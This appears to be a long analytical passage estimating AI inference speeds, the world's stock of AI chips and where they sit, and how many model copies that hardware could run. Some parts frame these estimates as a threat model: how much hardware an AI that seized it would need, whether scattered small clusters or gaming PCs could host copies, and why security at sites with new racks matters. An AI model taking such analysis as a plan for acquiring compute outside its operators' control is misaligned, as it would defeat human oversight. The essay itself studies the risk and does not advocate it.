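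Suppose the small model predicts five tokens and the large model accepts each with 80% probability. Erdil's formula gives (1 − 0.8⁵) / (1 − 0.8), or about 3.4 tokens per pass. If the small model takes a tenth of the large model's time per token, the copy writes about 2.2 times faster. Erdil found acceptance rates of 70 to 90% for pairs of Llama models, and calculated that speculative decoding would double the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at the same cost per token. The 70-billion-parameter model would be 66% faster.

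Speculative decoding requires extra arithmetic, some of it on guessed tokens that the model discards. This hardly matters in a small batch, where the processors would otherwise be partly idle, but it matters more in a large one. In a mixture-of-experts model, the guessed tokens may also need different experts, so each pass must read more weights. AA-AgentPerf allows speculative decoding, so its results may already include the speedup.

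Ma and Patterson mention diffusion models as a more radical alternative. These models, common in image generation, produce the whole output at once and then refine it over several steps. This mainly requires more arithmetic, which chipmakers find easier to supply than bandwidth. A diffusion language model that performed as well as current models would avoid the speed limit of generating one token at a time.

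### Memory on the chip

Cerebras and Groq designed chips that keep the weights in SRAM, which is fast memory on the processor chip itself. Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer. According to Cerebras, a wafer has 44 GB of SRAM with a total bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second. That is more than 6,000 times the bandwidth of an H100, and enough to read all 44 GB in about two microseconds.

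OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast* announced in August 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol could run on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens per second. The model is too big for one wafer, so Cerebras puts different layers on different wafers. For each token, intermediate results pass from wafer to wafer until the last one produces the output. While one wafer works on a copy's token, the rest can work for other copies.

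The disadvantage is limited memory capacity. V4 Pro's weights would fill at least 19 wafers at 4 bits, and the copies' caches would need more space. Ma and Patterson argue that on-chip memory alone isn't enough, because language models soon outgrew it and both companies had to add external memory. But Cerebras describes GPT-5.6 Sol's weights as sitting in on-chip memory, so the approach can still work for a large model if the operator has enough wafers. For now, the supply to customers is limited and OpenAI will choose among applicants, according to its *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode*.

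Other designs would bring the processor closer to ordinary memory. *Tri-Stack-PIM* (2026) proposes stacking memory and processing in layers. Ma and Patterson estimate that placing processors near memory could provide two to five times the bandwidth per watt of standard designs, though a stack is harder to cool.

### Paying for a faster copy

AI companies also sell faster output on their existing services. According to its *Fast mode* documentation, Anthropic offers up to 2.5 times the normal output speed on Claude Opus 5.5, from the same model at a higher price. Vercel, which resells access to models, says on its *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)* page that the mode gives each request more computing. A smaller batch would have that effect, although Anthropic doesn't disclose its method.

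SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please* reported in May 2026 that the standard version of Opus 4.6 ran at about 40 tokens per second. Its fast mode had exceeded 100 but later slowed to about 70, so a customer who pays for speed may get less of it over time.

The price of fast mode has fallen from $150 per million output tokens for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to $50 for Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Fast mode* page for its coding tool. These prices are a poor guide to how much hardware fast mode needs, because they include profit. SemiAnalysis believes that fast mode for Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's highest-margin product.

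### Compared with human thinking

The table compares several services from 2026, assuming that a person thinks at 380 words a minute. That is about two and a half times Barak's rate for speech, or a little over 8 tokens per second at his ratio of tokens to words. The speeds for the fast modes of Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and Opus 4.8 come from mtslive's *The Sol Also Rises*, and the Kimi K2.6 figure comes from VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model*. The standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol is calculated from OpenAI's claim that Ultrafast is up to 14 times faster.

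| Service | Tokens per second | Words a minute | Multiple of human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 40 | 1,800 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 54 | 2,400 | 6 |
| Codex, fast mode | 100 | 4,500 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | 150 | 6,750 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | 750 | 34,000 | 89 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 44,000 | 116 |

AI that runs at 10 to 100 times human speed, the range Amodei gives, is thus already on sale, at least when speed is measured in words per minute. This hardware can also reach the 50 times human speed that AI 2027 forecasts. But Amodei expects millions of copies at such speeds, and ordinary services, which run many more copies, are slower than his range.

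The human figure is very rough. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* puts the output of human thought at about 10 bits per second, the pace of a conversation. At Barak's speaking rate of about 3 tokens per second, the multiples in the table would be two and a half times higher. At Epoch AI's figure for human reading speed, 10 tokens per second, they would be slightly lower.

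A larger problem is that words per minute don't measure progress on a task. People do a lot of thinking without words, and a model may write thousands of tokens to solve a problem that an expert solves at a glance. Speed on one kind of task also doesn't carry over to others. A pocket calculator does sums far faster than any mathematician, but it can't do most of a mathematician's work. The multiples are useful only for tasks that both the person and the model can complete, and only after adjusting for how many tokens each task takes.

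Comparisons based on chip clock speeds are worse. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a 2024 forum post, correctly argued that clock speed is a poor measure of thinking speed. It noted that language models could then write only about 50 tokens per second in sequence, although the chips could process many requests in parallel. The hardware and methods of the time set that limit, and Ultrafast is now 15 times faster.

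### Waiting for the world

An agent that writes faster still has to wait for its tools. Artificial Analysis reports a median output of about 150 tokens per turn in AA-AgentPerf's sessions. With a one-second tool delay, a turn of that length takes 8.5 seconds at 20 tokens per second, 1.8 seconds at 180, and 1.2 seconds at 750. The highest writing speed is more than 37 times the lowest, but the turn finishes only about seven times faster because the one-second delay remains however fast the agent writes.

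Long stretches of reasoning benefit much more from higher speeds. About one turn in twenty has 2,000 tokens or more. A 2,000-token turn takes 101 seconds at the lowest speed and under 4 seconds at the highest, a 27-fold speedup.

Experiments can take hours or days. Suppose a research cycle has two hours of planning and analysis followed by a six-hour training run. Even instant thinking would shorten the cycle only from eight hours to six. OpenAI says its researchers often start a batch of experiments overnight and look at the results in the morning, and that Ultrafast is making it possible to do several rounds per working day. That claim comes from a product announcement and isn't backed by measurements. It is plausible for short experiments, where people and models spend much of the cycle deciding what to try next, but faster output can't speed up a training run that takes all night.

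Operators can reduce some of the waiting by running tools on faster processors, starting several tool calls at once, or testing an idea in a simulation before trying it for real. People are harder to speed up. A copy that needs a customer's answer or a manager's approval may wait for hours, whether it writes 40 tokens per second or 750.

While a copy waits for its tool, other copies can use the bandwidth. In the 150-token example, a copy running at 180 tokens per second spends over half of each turn waiting, so the server can keep more than twice as many sessions open as are generating tokens at any moment, if their caches fit in memory.

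Extra speed is most valuable for long chains of reasoning that rarely need an outside response. A group of copies could use fast hardware for the steps that everything else depends on and run the rest slowly and cheaply. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* similarly recommends that engineers use Ultrafast for the few problems that matter most and Standard for routine tasks in parallel.

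## How much AI hardware exists and where it is

Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so estimates of the world's total start from their financial accounts. Epoch AI considers its *AI Chip Sales* database, last updated in November 2026, the most complete public count.

### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to estimate the number of chips sold by Nvidia, the largest seller. Epoch AI takes Nvidia's quarterly revenue from computing hardware, splits it between chip models based on Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides each model's share by an estimated price.

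Revenue-based estimates of how many chips Nvidia has sold depend on the assumed price per chip. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had earned $100 billion from 4 million Hopper chips (the generation of the H100 and H200) outside China, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimates Hopper revenue at $126 billion, which would mean 5 million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000. Its model gives 4.3 million by October 2025. For the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, the model gives 2.54 million, about 15% below Huang's 3 million.

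The other estimates are less certain. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI infers the number from Broadcom's comments on revenue and a model of production costs. Epoch AI relies on outside analysts for Huawei and has the least confidence in its figures for Amazon. Most of its 90% ranges extend about a factor of 1.5 above and below the central estimate.

To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts each one to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. A TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's quarterly tables, Huawei's Ascend 910B counts as about a third of one.

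In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a figure that probably leaves out the last months of 2025. Epoch AI later wrote that 3.4 million chips in GB200 and GB300 systems made up roughly 40% of the world's arithmetic capacity at the end of 2025. Each of these chips does about 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so together they equal about 8.5 million H100s, which implies a world total of about 21 million H100-equivalents.

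Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Extrapolating from the 21 million at that pace gives about 34 million by mid-2026 and a little over 40 million by the end of September. If the mid-2026 figure is off by up to a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the actual total could be anywhere from 23 to 51 million.

### Chips that aren't running

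Epoch AI's database counts delivered chips, including any that haven't been switched on. *What you need to know about AI chips* (Epoch AI, 2026) notes that chips sit in warehouses when the grid can't supply enough power, but it doesn't report how often this happens. The database also doesn't account for chips being retired, but this has little effect on the total, which consists mostly of recent sales.

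Fast growth makes even a short delay costly. If the total grows g-fold a year and every chip waits d years before it starts work, the share not yet running is:

1 − g^(−d)

If the stock of delivered hardware grows 2.6-fold a year, a three-month delay between delivery and use leaves 21% of it unused, and a six-month delay leaves 38%. With a three-month delay, about 27 million of the 34 million H100-equivalents delivered by mid-2026 would be in use.

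Those chips are also idle some of the time. If they were busy 70% of the time (an assumed figure), they would do as much work in a year as 19 million chips running constantly. Idle time doesn't reduce how many copies could run at once, and an operator who wanted as many copies as possible could fill the idle hours.

Even busy chips fall well short of their specifications. Epoch AI fitted a model of inference to 111 test runs of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 and found that Nvidia chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. Accounting for these shortfalls lowered a GB200 rack's predicted output on short requests from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000.

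### Why arithmetic speed is a poor guide

The H100 and H200 have similar processors, and Epoch AI's sales tables count each as one H100-equivalent. However, the H200 has 141 GB of memory, against the H100's 80 GB, so a server with eight H200s can hold V4 Pro's weights but one with eight H100s can't.

The length of each copy's context has an even larger effect on how much the hardware can produce. Epoch AI estimated the output of all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 if they ran Kimi K2.6. They could produce 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000 input tokens per request, 6 billion with 25,000, and 500 million with 128,000. The chips are the same in each case, so a count of H100-equivalents would not reflect this fortyfold drop.

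In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) proposed a different measure, the Inference Performance Index. It estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once, taking into account its memory, low-precision arithmetic and links to other chips. Each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*).

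| Measure | 8-bit arithmetic | Inference Performance Index |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in total capacity, year to mid-2026 | 2.6-fold | 4.6-fold (90% range 4.2 to 5.1) |
| Blackwell's share of the total | 50% | 73% |
| One GB300 compared with one H200 | about 2.5 | 8 |

Google's TPU v7 supplies another 14% of capacity by the index, and the remaining 13% comes from millions of Hoppers, older TPUs, and chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The gap between older and newer chips is much smaller for training. IFP, a US think tank, estimated that Chinese labs could match American training supercomputers by using Hoppers, at about 50% extra cost. So a large stock of old chips that would make a strong training cluster may run few agents with long contexts.

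Installation delays also leave a larger share of capacity unused by this measure, because so much of it is new. With 4.6-fold growth, a three-month delay leaves 32% of inference capacity unused, compared with 21% of arithmetic capacity.

### How far to trust the index

The index estimates what the hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI checked it with Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. Comparisons between chips still hold if every chip falls short by half. If only the B300 and GB300 do, the index overstates the year's growth, because these chips make up 47% of its total and few had shipped by mid-2025. Halving their contribution would lower that growth to roughly 3.5-fold, which is still faster than the growth in arithmetic capacity.

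Results vary widely in tests with real software. AA-AgentPerf's 41-fold gap between the GB300 and a less finely tuned H200 is five times the index's ratio. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) describes an AMD chip that went from 192 to 3,660 tokens per second on the same model between February and May, after three changes to the serving software. These figures come from an investor's website, but a 19-fold gain without new hardware would be larger than any difference between chip generations in the index.

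Epoch AI expects growth to slow, for two reasons. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much inference capacity as those sold a year earlier, and total capacity can't keep growing 4.6-fold a year when the additions grow only 3.3-fold. The step from Hopper to Blackwell was also unusually large. By the index, a chip in Nvidia's next system, the VR200 (part of its Vera Rubin platform), is worth about 2.2 GB300s.

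Nvidia claims a much larger gain. ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that VR200 racks running Kimi K3 had more than ten times the throughput per watt of GB300 racks at the same response speed. The result is preliminary, and the benchmark's organisers had not yet confirmed it. A comparison at one response speed can also overstate the newer system's advantage, because older hardware loses most of its capacity near its top speed. In Nvidia's training tests, the new chip was at most twice as fast as a GB300, which is close to Epoch AI's ratio for inference.

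### Racks, sites and countries

Most of the world's capacity to run AI agents is in equipment that few buildings could house. Epoch AI found that Nvidia sells Blackwell chips overwhelmingly in racks of 72. Wing VC cites a SemiAnalysis test in which each B200 chip produced 941 tokens per second in an eight-chip server and 4,130 in a 72-chip rack. If Blackwell chips accounted for half of the 34 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, there were about 7 million of them, enough to fill about 95,000 racks. Those racks would hold nearly three-quarters of the world's capacity to run agents.

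The largest sites have thousands of racks each. Epoch AI's ranking of September 2026 puts SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee first, at about 946 MW of IT power, which excludes cooling. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's original Colossus, which needed about 300 MW according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The leading site's power had been doubling every year until then, and it has grown slightly faster since.

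No single site has a large share of the total. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, once the largest that Epoch AI knew of, has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, or around 3% of the world's hardware at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also finds that much of the world's AI compute is used outside the top AI labs, so the hardware has many users as well as many locations.

AI compute is much more concentrated by country. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

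China's share is hard to measure because some chips are smuggled in. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its central estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. That implies China has roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, about a tenth of the world's 21 million, which is in line with the customs estimate. Supply is growing so fast that Broadcom shipped as much computing power in TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone as China's estimated total.

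### Running many copies outside the big sites

A million copies would need far less hardware than a giant site holds if the chips are new. At the 57.5 agents per chip that AA-AgentPerf measured with V4 Pro, a million copies writing 20 tokens per second would need about 17,400 GB300 chips, or 240 racks. Apple reportedly paid $3.7 to $4 million per rack, so the hardware would cost a little under $1 billion. Including cooling and other overheads, the racks would draw perhaps 35 to 50 MW, about a twentieth of Colossus 2's power. The requests in that test averaged only 27,000 tokens, and longer contexts would require more racks.

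A group of that size could be hard to find among the world's data centres. 17,400 GB300s can do about as much arithmetic as 43,000 H100s, which is 7% of the computing power that smugglers have probably brought into China. But the smugglers had willing buyers and several years, and an AI that seized hardware might have neither.

Older chips make this much harder. At the index's ratio, the same million copies would need about 140,000 H200s, which would draw close to 200 MW with overheads, two-thirds as much as the original Colossus. Based on AA-AgentPerf's untuned result, they would need 700,000 chips. Security at the sites with the newest racks therefore matters much more than a count of H100-equivalents would suggest.

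It is unclear how much capacity is in small clusters, because Epoch AI's sales figures don't separate chips in places like university server rooms from those in large data centres such as Colossus 2. In the index, all chips other than Blackwell and TPU v7 make up 13% of inference capacity. Much of that is also in large data centres, so 13% is a rough upper limit on the share in small clusters of older equipment. Small clusters of new eight-chip Blackwell servers would add to that share. Each of these servers can run hundreds of copies, so a few thousand scattered servers could still support a large population.

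Epoch AI's count excludes all consumer devices, including gaming cards, which some people use for AI, and the chips in self-driving cars. Nvidia has earned more than 80% of its revenue from data centres since 2024, so its recent sales of gaming hardware are small by comparison, but this figure doesn't cover the phones and laptops that other companies make.

However many there are, home machines are badly suited to running large models. If 30 gaming PCs, each with 32 GB of graphics memory, divided V4 Pro's layers between them, they would have just enough memory for the weights and some caches. Every token would have to pass through all 30 machines in turn. If each hop over the internet took 20 milliseconds, a copy would generate fewer than two tokens per second, slower than a person talks. The group could raise its total output by running several copies at once, but each copy would still be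 that slow. All of them would stop if an owner switched off a PC whose layers no other machine held.

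## Turning hardware into a number of copies

Estimates of how many copies the available hardware could run range from about 100,000 to several billion. They all divide a supply by what one copy or one worker needs, but some measure that supply in arithmetic operations and others in tokens or memory.

### Training compute divided by running compute

Karnofsky's several hundred million copies come from comparing the cost of training a model with the cost of running it:

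N = C / (r × T)

- N is the number of copies running at once.
- C is the number of arithmetic operations that training took.
- r is the number of operations per second that one copy needs.
- T is the time, in seconds, in which the copies use up as many operations as the training did.

Suppose training takes 10³⁰ operations and a copy needs 10¹⁴ per second. The same number of operations could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years, so the owner could instead run 317 million copies for a year each. The inputs are round numbers for illustration, but the result is of the size Karnofsky described. The choice of a year is arbitrary. If training took 100 days, the same cluster could run about 1.2 billion copies at once for another 100 days.

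Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did a similar calculation for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. He assumed that training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, so the cluster performed about 3 × 10¹⁸ per second. With 500 billion parameters and two operations per parameter, each token takes 10¹² operations, so the cluster could process 3 million tokens per second. Davidson allowed a deliberately high 10 tokens per second for everything a person thinks, says and writes, which gave him 300,000 copies.

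The size of the model cancels out of this calculation. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training data, and running the model takes about two per token. In the time it took to train the model, the cluster could therefore run it on three times as many tokens as the training data contained. On Davidson's assumptions, GPT-4 was trained on 10 trillion tokens in 115 days, so the cluster could run it on 30 trillion tokens in that time, or 3 million per second. A model with ten times the parameters takes ten times as much compute to train on the same data, but also ten times as much to run. Davidson got 3 million copies for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6 because he assumed that each would be trained on ten times as much data as the one before.

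BlueDot Impact's *Counting AGIs* tried several methods on the same projected training runs. One assumes that the cost per token stays flat as models improve. It starts with 26 million daily ChatGPT users, each sending 15 queries a day that produce 2,000 tokens each, or about 9 million tokens per second in total. At 13.3 tokens per second per person, that is the output of 675,000 people. The essay then multiplies this by 185, the projected growth in the largest training run by 2027, and gets 125 million human professionals. Another method divides the computing power of the same 2027 cluster by an estimate of the brain's and gets 449,000, which is lower by a factor of 278.

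The essay also makes an estimate for 2030 by counting chips. It assumes 102 million H100-equivalents and a model 100 times the size of GPT-4. Each chip could run the model at 2.56 tokens per second, for a total of 261 million tokens per second. That equals the output of 20 million people at Davidson's rate, or 225 million at the average typist's 1.16 tokens per second.

The essay's overall averages are less useful. It averages all its figures for 2025 to 2035, except the ten highest and ten lowest, and gets 61 million. It then multiplies by 24 to reach about 1.5 billion. The 24 combines a factor of three because AI doesn't sleep, four for rival projects, and two for moving training chips to inference. The essay's projected training runs grow more than 7,000-fold over that period, so the average doesn't describe any particular year. The essay recommends looking at the numbers for a single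 year instead.

All these methods except the one based on ChatGPT's traffic and the chip count leave out memory. They assume that a cluster is as efficient at running a model as at training it, which is far too optimistic when contexts are long.

### Computing power divided by the brain's

The brain estimate is 10¹⁵ operations per second. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith wrote that this was more likely than not enough to do tasks as well as the brain, given the right software.

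Epoch AI applied the figure to OpenAI in October 2025. It estimated that OpenAI had 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them, about 480,000, to run models. Allowing for idle time and inefficiency, those chips performed about 10²⁵ operations a day, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ per second. Dividing by 10¹⁵ operations per second per worker gives 116,000 workers, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000.

Epoch AI calls this around 500 times smaller than its main estimate of 7 million workers, but its own figures give a ratio of 60 to 70. Part of that gap arises because the brain calculation has each worker running day and night, while the main estimate counts eight-hour days. Counting the simulated brains in eight-hour shifts too gives about 350,000 workers and reduces the gap to 20-fold.

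The rest of the gap arises because GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, uses much less arithmetic than the brain estimate allows. Epoch AI estimates that it uses 100 to 600 billion operations per token. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens to do an hour of human work on software tasks. A copy that also took an hour would use 28 to 278 tokens per second. That requires between 3 × 10¹² and 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 6 to 360 times less than the brain estimate.

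For tasks that models can already do, dividing the available compute by the brain's computing power gives too few workers. That method could still be right for a future system that does everything a person can, since nobody knows how much compute such a system would need. The estimate of the brain's computing power is also uncertain. One commenter on *Counting AGIs* preferred 10¹⁴, which would give ten times as many workers.

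### Tokens divided by tokens per worker

Epoch AI's main estimate avoids the brain by asking how many tokens OpenAI's models process in a day. It approached this from two directions:

- **Hardware.** 10²⁵ operations a day, at 100 to 600 billion per token, is between roughly 10 and 100 trillion tokens.
- **Usage.** ChatGPT handled about 4 billion messages a day. At an average of 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for developers who use the models directly, that is 20 trillion tokens.

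Combining them gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. The agreement is reassuring, although the figure of 4 billion messages is extrapolated from 2.6 billion in June 2025.

The number of workers depends on how many tokens one worker is worth. At 380 words a minute, a person thinks the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens would equal about 80 million workers. But a model may need more tokens than a person for the same job. The software tasks mentioned above come from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. On those tasks, a model uses 800,000 to 8 million tokens to match a person's working day, so 19 trillion tokens would equal 2.4 to 24 million workers.

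Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The median implies about 2.7 million tokens per worker per day, which is much closer to the METR figures than to the thinking rate. That seems sensible, because the METR figures come from finished tasks. The top of the interval is 750 times the bottom, even though the estimate covers only one company, one year and one main model.

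An estimate of the number of copies depends on which tokens are counted. In a chat, the model reads and writes similar amounts. But coding agents mostly reread old text from the cache, so counting every token in a median AgentX request would make the agent's work look 320 times larger than counting only the tokens it wrote. Company totals are easy to misread in this way. Epoch AI thinks the 1.2 billion tokens per second that Google reported for its platforms probably include input, and that output might be only about 130 million tokens per second.

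Multiplying by speed can inflate the count in a similar way. 01.me started with 6.8 million "digital employees" and multiplied by 10 to 100 to estimate that they could produce as much code and documents as 68 to 680 million people. It doesn't apply this multiplier to work in ordinary desktop software. On OSWorld, a test of such work, the best agent succeeded 72.7% of the time, compared with 72.4% for people, but agents take 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps, and each step takes longer as the task goes on.

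### Memory divided by memory per copy

HBM production limits how many AI chips manufacturers can build, so projected HBM shipments can be used to estimate the number of chips. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculated how many GB300-equivalents could be built with the HBM they expect suppliers to ship from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied that by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

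The result was 33 to 171 million copies of the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each copy is a session, and Li and Bye compare sessions with workers by the hours they run. A copy that runs nonstop covers the hours of 4.2 full-time employees. Copies of the most capable models would therefore match the hours of 140 to 700 million employees, and the V4 Pro copies would match those of 8 billion, about as many as there are people in the world. This comparison doesn't account for how fast or how well the copies work.

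The number of chips behind the estimate can be roughly reconstructed from AA-AgentPerf, which measured 57.5 V4 Pro agents per GB300. At that rate, 1.9 billion copies would need about 33 million GB300s, which perform as much 8-bit arithmetic as 83 million H100s. That is plausible for three years of production, because AI 2027 forecast a world total of 100 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. The 33 to 171 million frontier copies would be only one to five per chip on those 33 million GB300s.

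If Li and Bye used a different density, the number of chips changes, but the ratio between the two results doesn't. The same hardware runs 11 to 58 times as many copies of V4 Pro as of a frontier model. Larger weights, larger caches and faster service could all contribute to the difference, but the companies that know the causes don't publish them.

Both totals assume that all the hardware runs agents. Li and Bye note that slow construction of data centres could delay some of this capacity. They also calculate that if only 20% of the computing served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers kept up their recent fivefold growth, their revenue would reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. So unless prices fall sharply or demand grows even faster, much of the capacity would have no customers. That would be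 a serious problem for investors, and the idle capacity would make it easier for someone to run many copies for another purpose.

### Choosing a number and a speed together

AI 2027 estimates how many copies a leading AI company could run for its own research in 2027. It uses memory bandwidth as well as capacity, so it gives a speed for each number of copies.

The forecast's hypothetical inference chip has 17.8 TB of memory, 100 times the arithmetic speed of an H100 and 200 times its bandwidth. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 TB at 4 bits per parameter. Setting aside another 1.8 TB leaves 11 TB for context caches, enough by the forecast's estimate for 440 copies with 20,000 tokens of context each. Each step reads the 16 TB of weights and caches at 720 TB per second and produces one token per copy, so each copy writes 45 tokens per second. A thousand such chips could run 440,000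 copies.

The operator could instead spread each instance of the model over ten chips and run only ten copies on each instance. The thousand chips would then run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. Each copy would be 30 times faster, but total output would fall to about a fifteenth.

AI 2027 chose points between these extremes:

| Period | Inference chips | Model size, parameters | Copies | Tokens per second, each copy |
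|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2027 | 4,000 | 10 trillion | 300,000 | 230 |
| Last quarter of 2027 | 10,000 | 2 trillion | 600,000 | 430 |

The forecast's summary gives higher figures for the end of the year, a million copies at 50 times human speed. The forecast assumes that humans think at 10 words per second, which makes 430 tokens per second only 32 times human speed. The table's copies would do as much thinking as 19 million people, while the summary's would do as much as 50 million. The quarterly figures are averages, so growth in the number of copies during the quarter could explain part of the difference.

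Two of the inputs now look doubtful, and correcting them would change the number of copies in opposite directions. The 440 copies share 11 TB of memory, so each token of context takes 1.25 megabytes. That is five times as much as in the common cache design and about 250 times as much as in V4 Pro. A 10-trillion-parameter model might need a larger cache, but probably not one that large. The forecast also leaves out the limit on how much arithmetic the chips can do. Each token would take 20 trillion operations, so 440 copies at 45 tokens per second would need 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, twice the peak 8-bit speed of 100 H100s. Smaller caches would make room in memory for more copies, but the chips would already be too slow to run 440 at that speed.

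The forecast's figure for the world's hardware has held up better. It predicted 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and extrapolating from Epoch AI's figures suggests that the world passed that total around the end of September. The forecast's assumption that the model shrinks is much more speculative, because it requires AI researchers to make such rapid progress in 2027 that a model a fifth the size is far more capable. Without that progress, the copies in the final quarter would be fewer or slower.

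### The same chips for every method

To compare the methods fairly, the table below applies them all to the same hardware, the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives detailed figures for these chips, counting 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s in 48,000 racks. The chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the time. Together they have about 800,000 TB of HBM and a peak 8-bit speed of 1.7 × 10²² operations per second. The table assumes that every chip runs copies and none are used for training.

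| Method | Copies at once | Speed of each copy, tokens per second | Total tokens per second | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Davidson's GPT-4 | 680 million | 10 | 6.8 billion | 220 million |
| Arithmetic, brain estimate | 7 million | – | – | 20 million |
| Token output, Kimi K2.6, 8,000 tokens of input | 570 million | 35 | 20 billion | 640 million |
| Token output, Kimi K2.6, 25,000 tokens of input | 170 million | 35 | 6 billion | 190 million |
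| Token output, Kimi K2.6, 128,000 tokens of input | 14 million | 35 | 0.5 billion | 16 million |
| Memory, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 160 million | 20 | 3.2 billion | 100 million |
| Memory, frontier models | 3 to 14 million | 40 | 0.1 to 0.6 billion | 4 to 18 million |
| Bandwidth, 10 trillion parameters | 3 million | 230 | 0.7 billion | 21 million |

The conversions are as follows:

- **Arithmetic.** Both rows assume that the chips reach 40% of their peak speed, as AI 2027 does for its projections.
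- **Token output.** The totals are Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. Dividing by 35 tokens per second, the slowest speed that it assumes users will accept, gives the most copies the chips could serve.
- **Memory.** The chips hold as much HBM as 2.8 million GB300s. The V4 Pro row uses 57.5 copies per GB300 and the slowest of Artificial Analysis's speed targets. The frontier row keeps Li and Bye's ratio between the two kinds of model, and assumes 40 tokens per second, the speed of Claude Opus 4.6.
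- **Bandwidth.** This row scales up the first-quarter figures from AI 2027, because the chips have 9.6 times the bandwidth of that cluster.
- **Workers.** One worker is 2.7 million tokens a day, the rate behind Epoch AI's median. In the brain row, each copy counts as three workers on eight-hour shifts.

Even on identical chips, estimates of the number of copies range from 3 million to 680 million. They are closer together when the methods describe similar work. Kimi K2.6 with 25,000 tokens of input gives 190 million workers, and V4 Pro in AA-AgentPerf, where requests average 27,000 tokens, gives 100 million. These two estimates differ by less than a factor of two, even though the first comes from a theoretical model that Epoch AI calibrated against test runs and the second from a measurement with a larger AI model.

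Davidson's method also gives a similar number, 220 million, but only because two errors cancel. He assumed that each token takes 10¹² operations, about 16 times as many as Kimi K2.6 needs, which lowers the count. He also ignored memory and the compute needed to process prompts, which raises it. With Kimi K2.6's 64 billion operations per token, his formula would give 11 billion copies, about 60 times as many as Epoch AI's estimate for agents with 25,000 tokens of input.

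Power use gives another rough check. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the world's AI chips together needed over 10 gigawatts. According to the hardware news site Wccftech, a megawatt supports 2,600 V4 Pro agents on H200s and 61,400 on GB300s. At those rates, 10 gigawatts could run about 26 million copies on chips like the H200 or 610 million on GB300s. The real mix of chips would support a number somewhere between, and the table's 160 million for the newest 40% is also within that range.

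### Which assumption matters most

Much of the gap between the published figures comes from how much hardware each one assumes. Epoch AI's 7 million workers run on 480,000 H100-equivalents at one company in 2025. The 8 billion in Li and Bye's comparison run on roughly 83 million, which is all that manufacturers might build in three years. The second figure is about 1,100 times the first, and hardware accounts for a factor of about 170. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so even a one-year difference between estimates matters.

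The amount of hardware is one of the more precisely known inputs. Once an estimate specifies the year and whose chips it counts, the remaining uncertainty is around 1.5-fold in either direction. A later section covers how much of the world's hardware one system could actually use.

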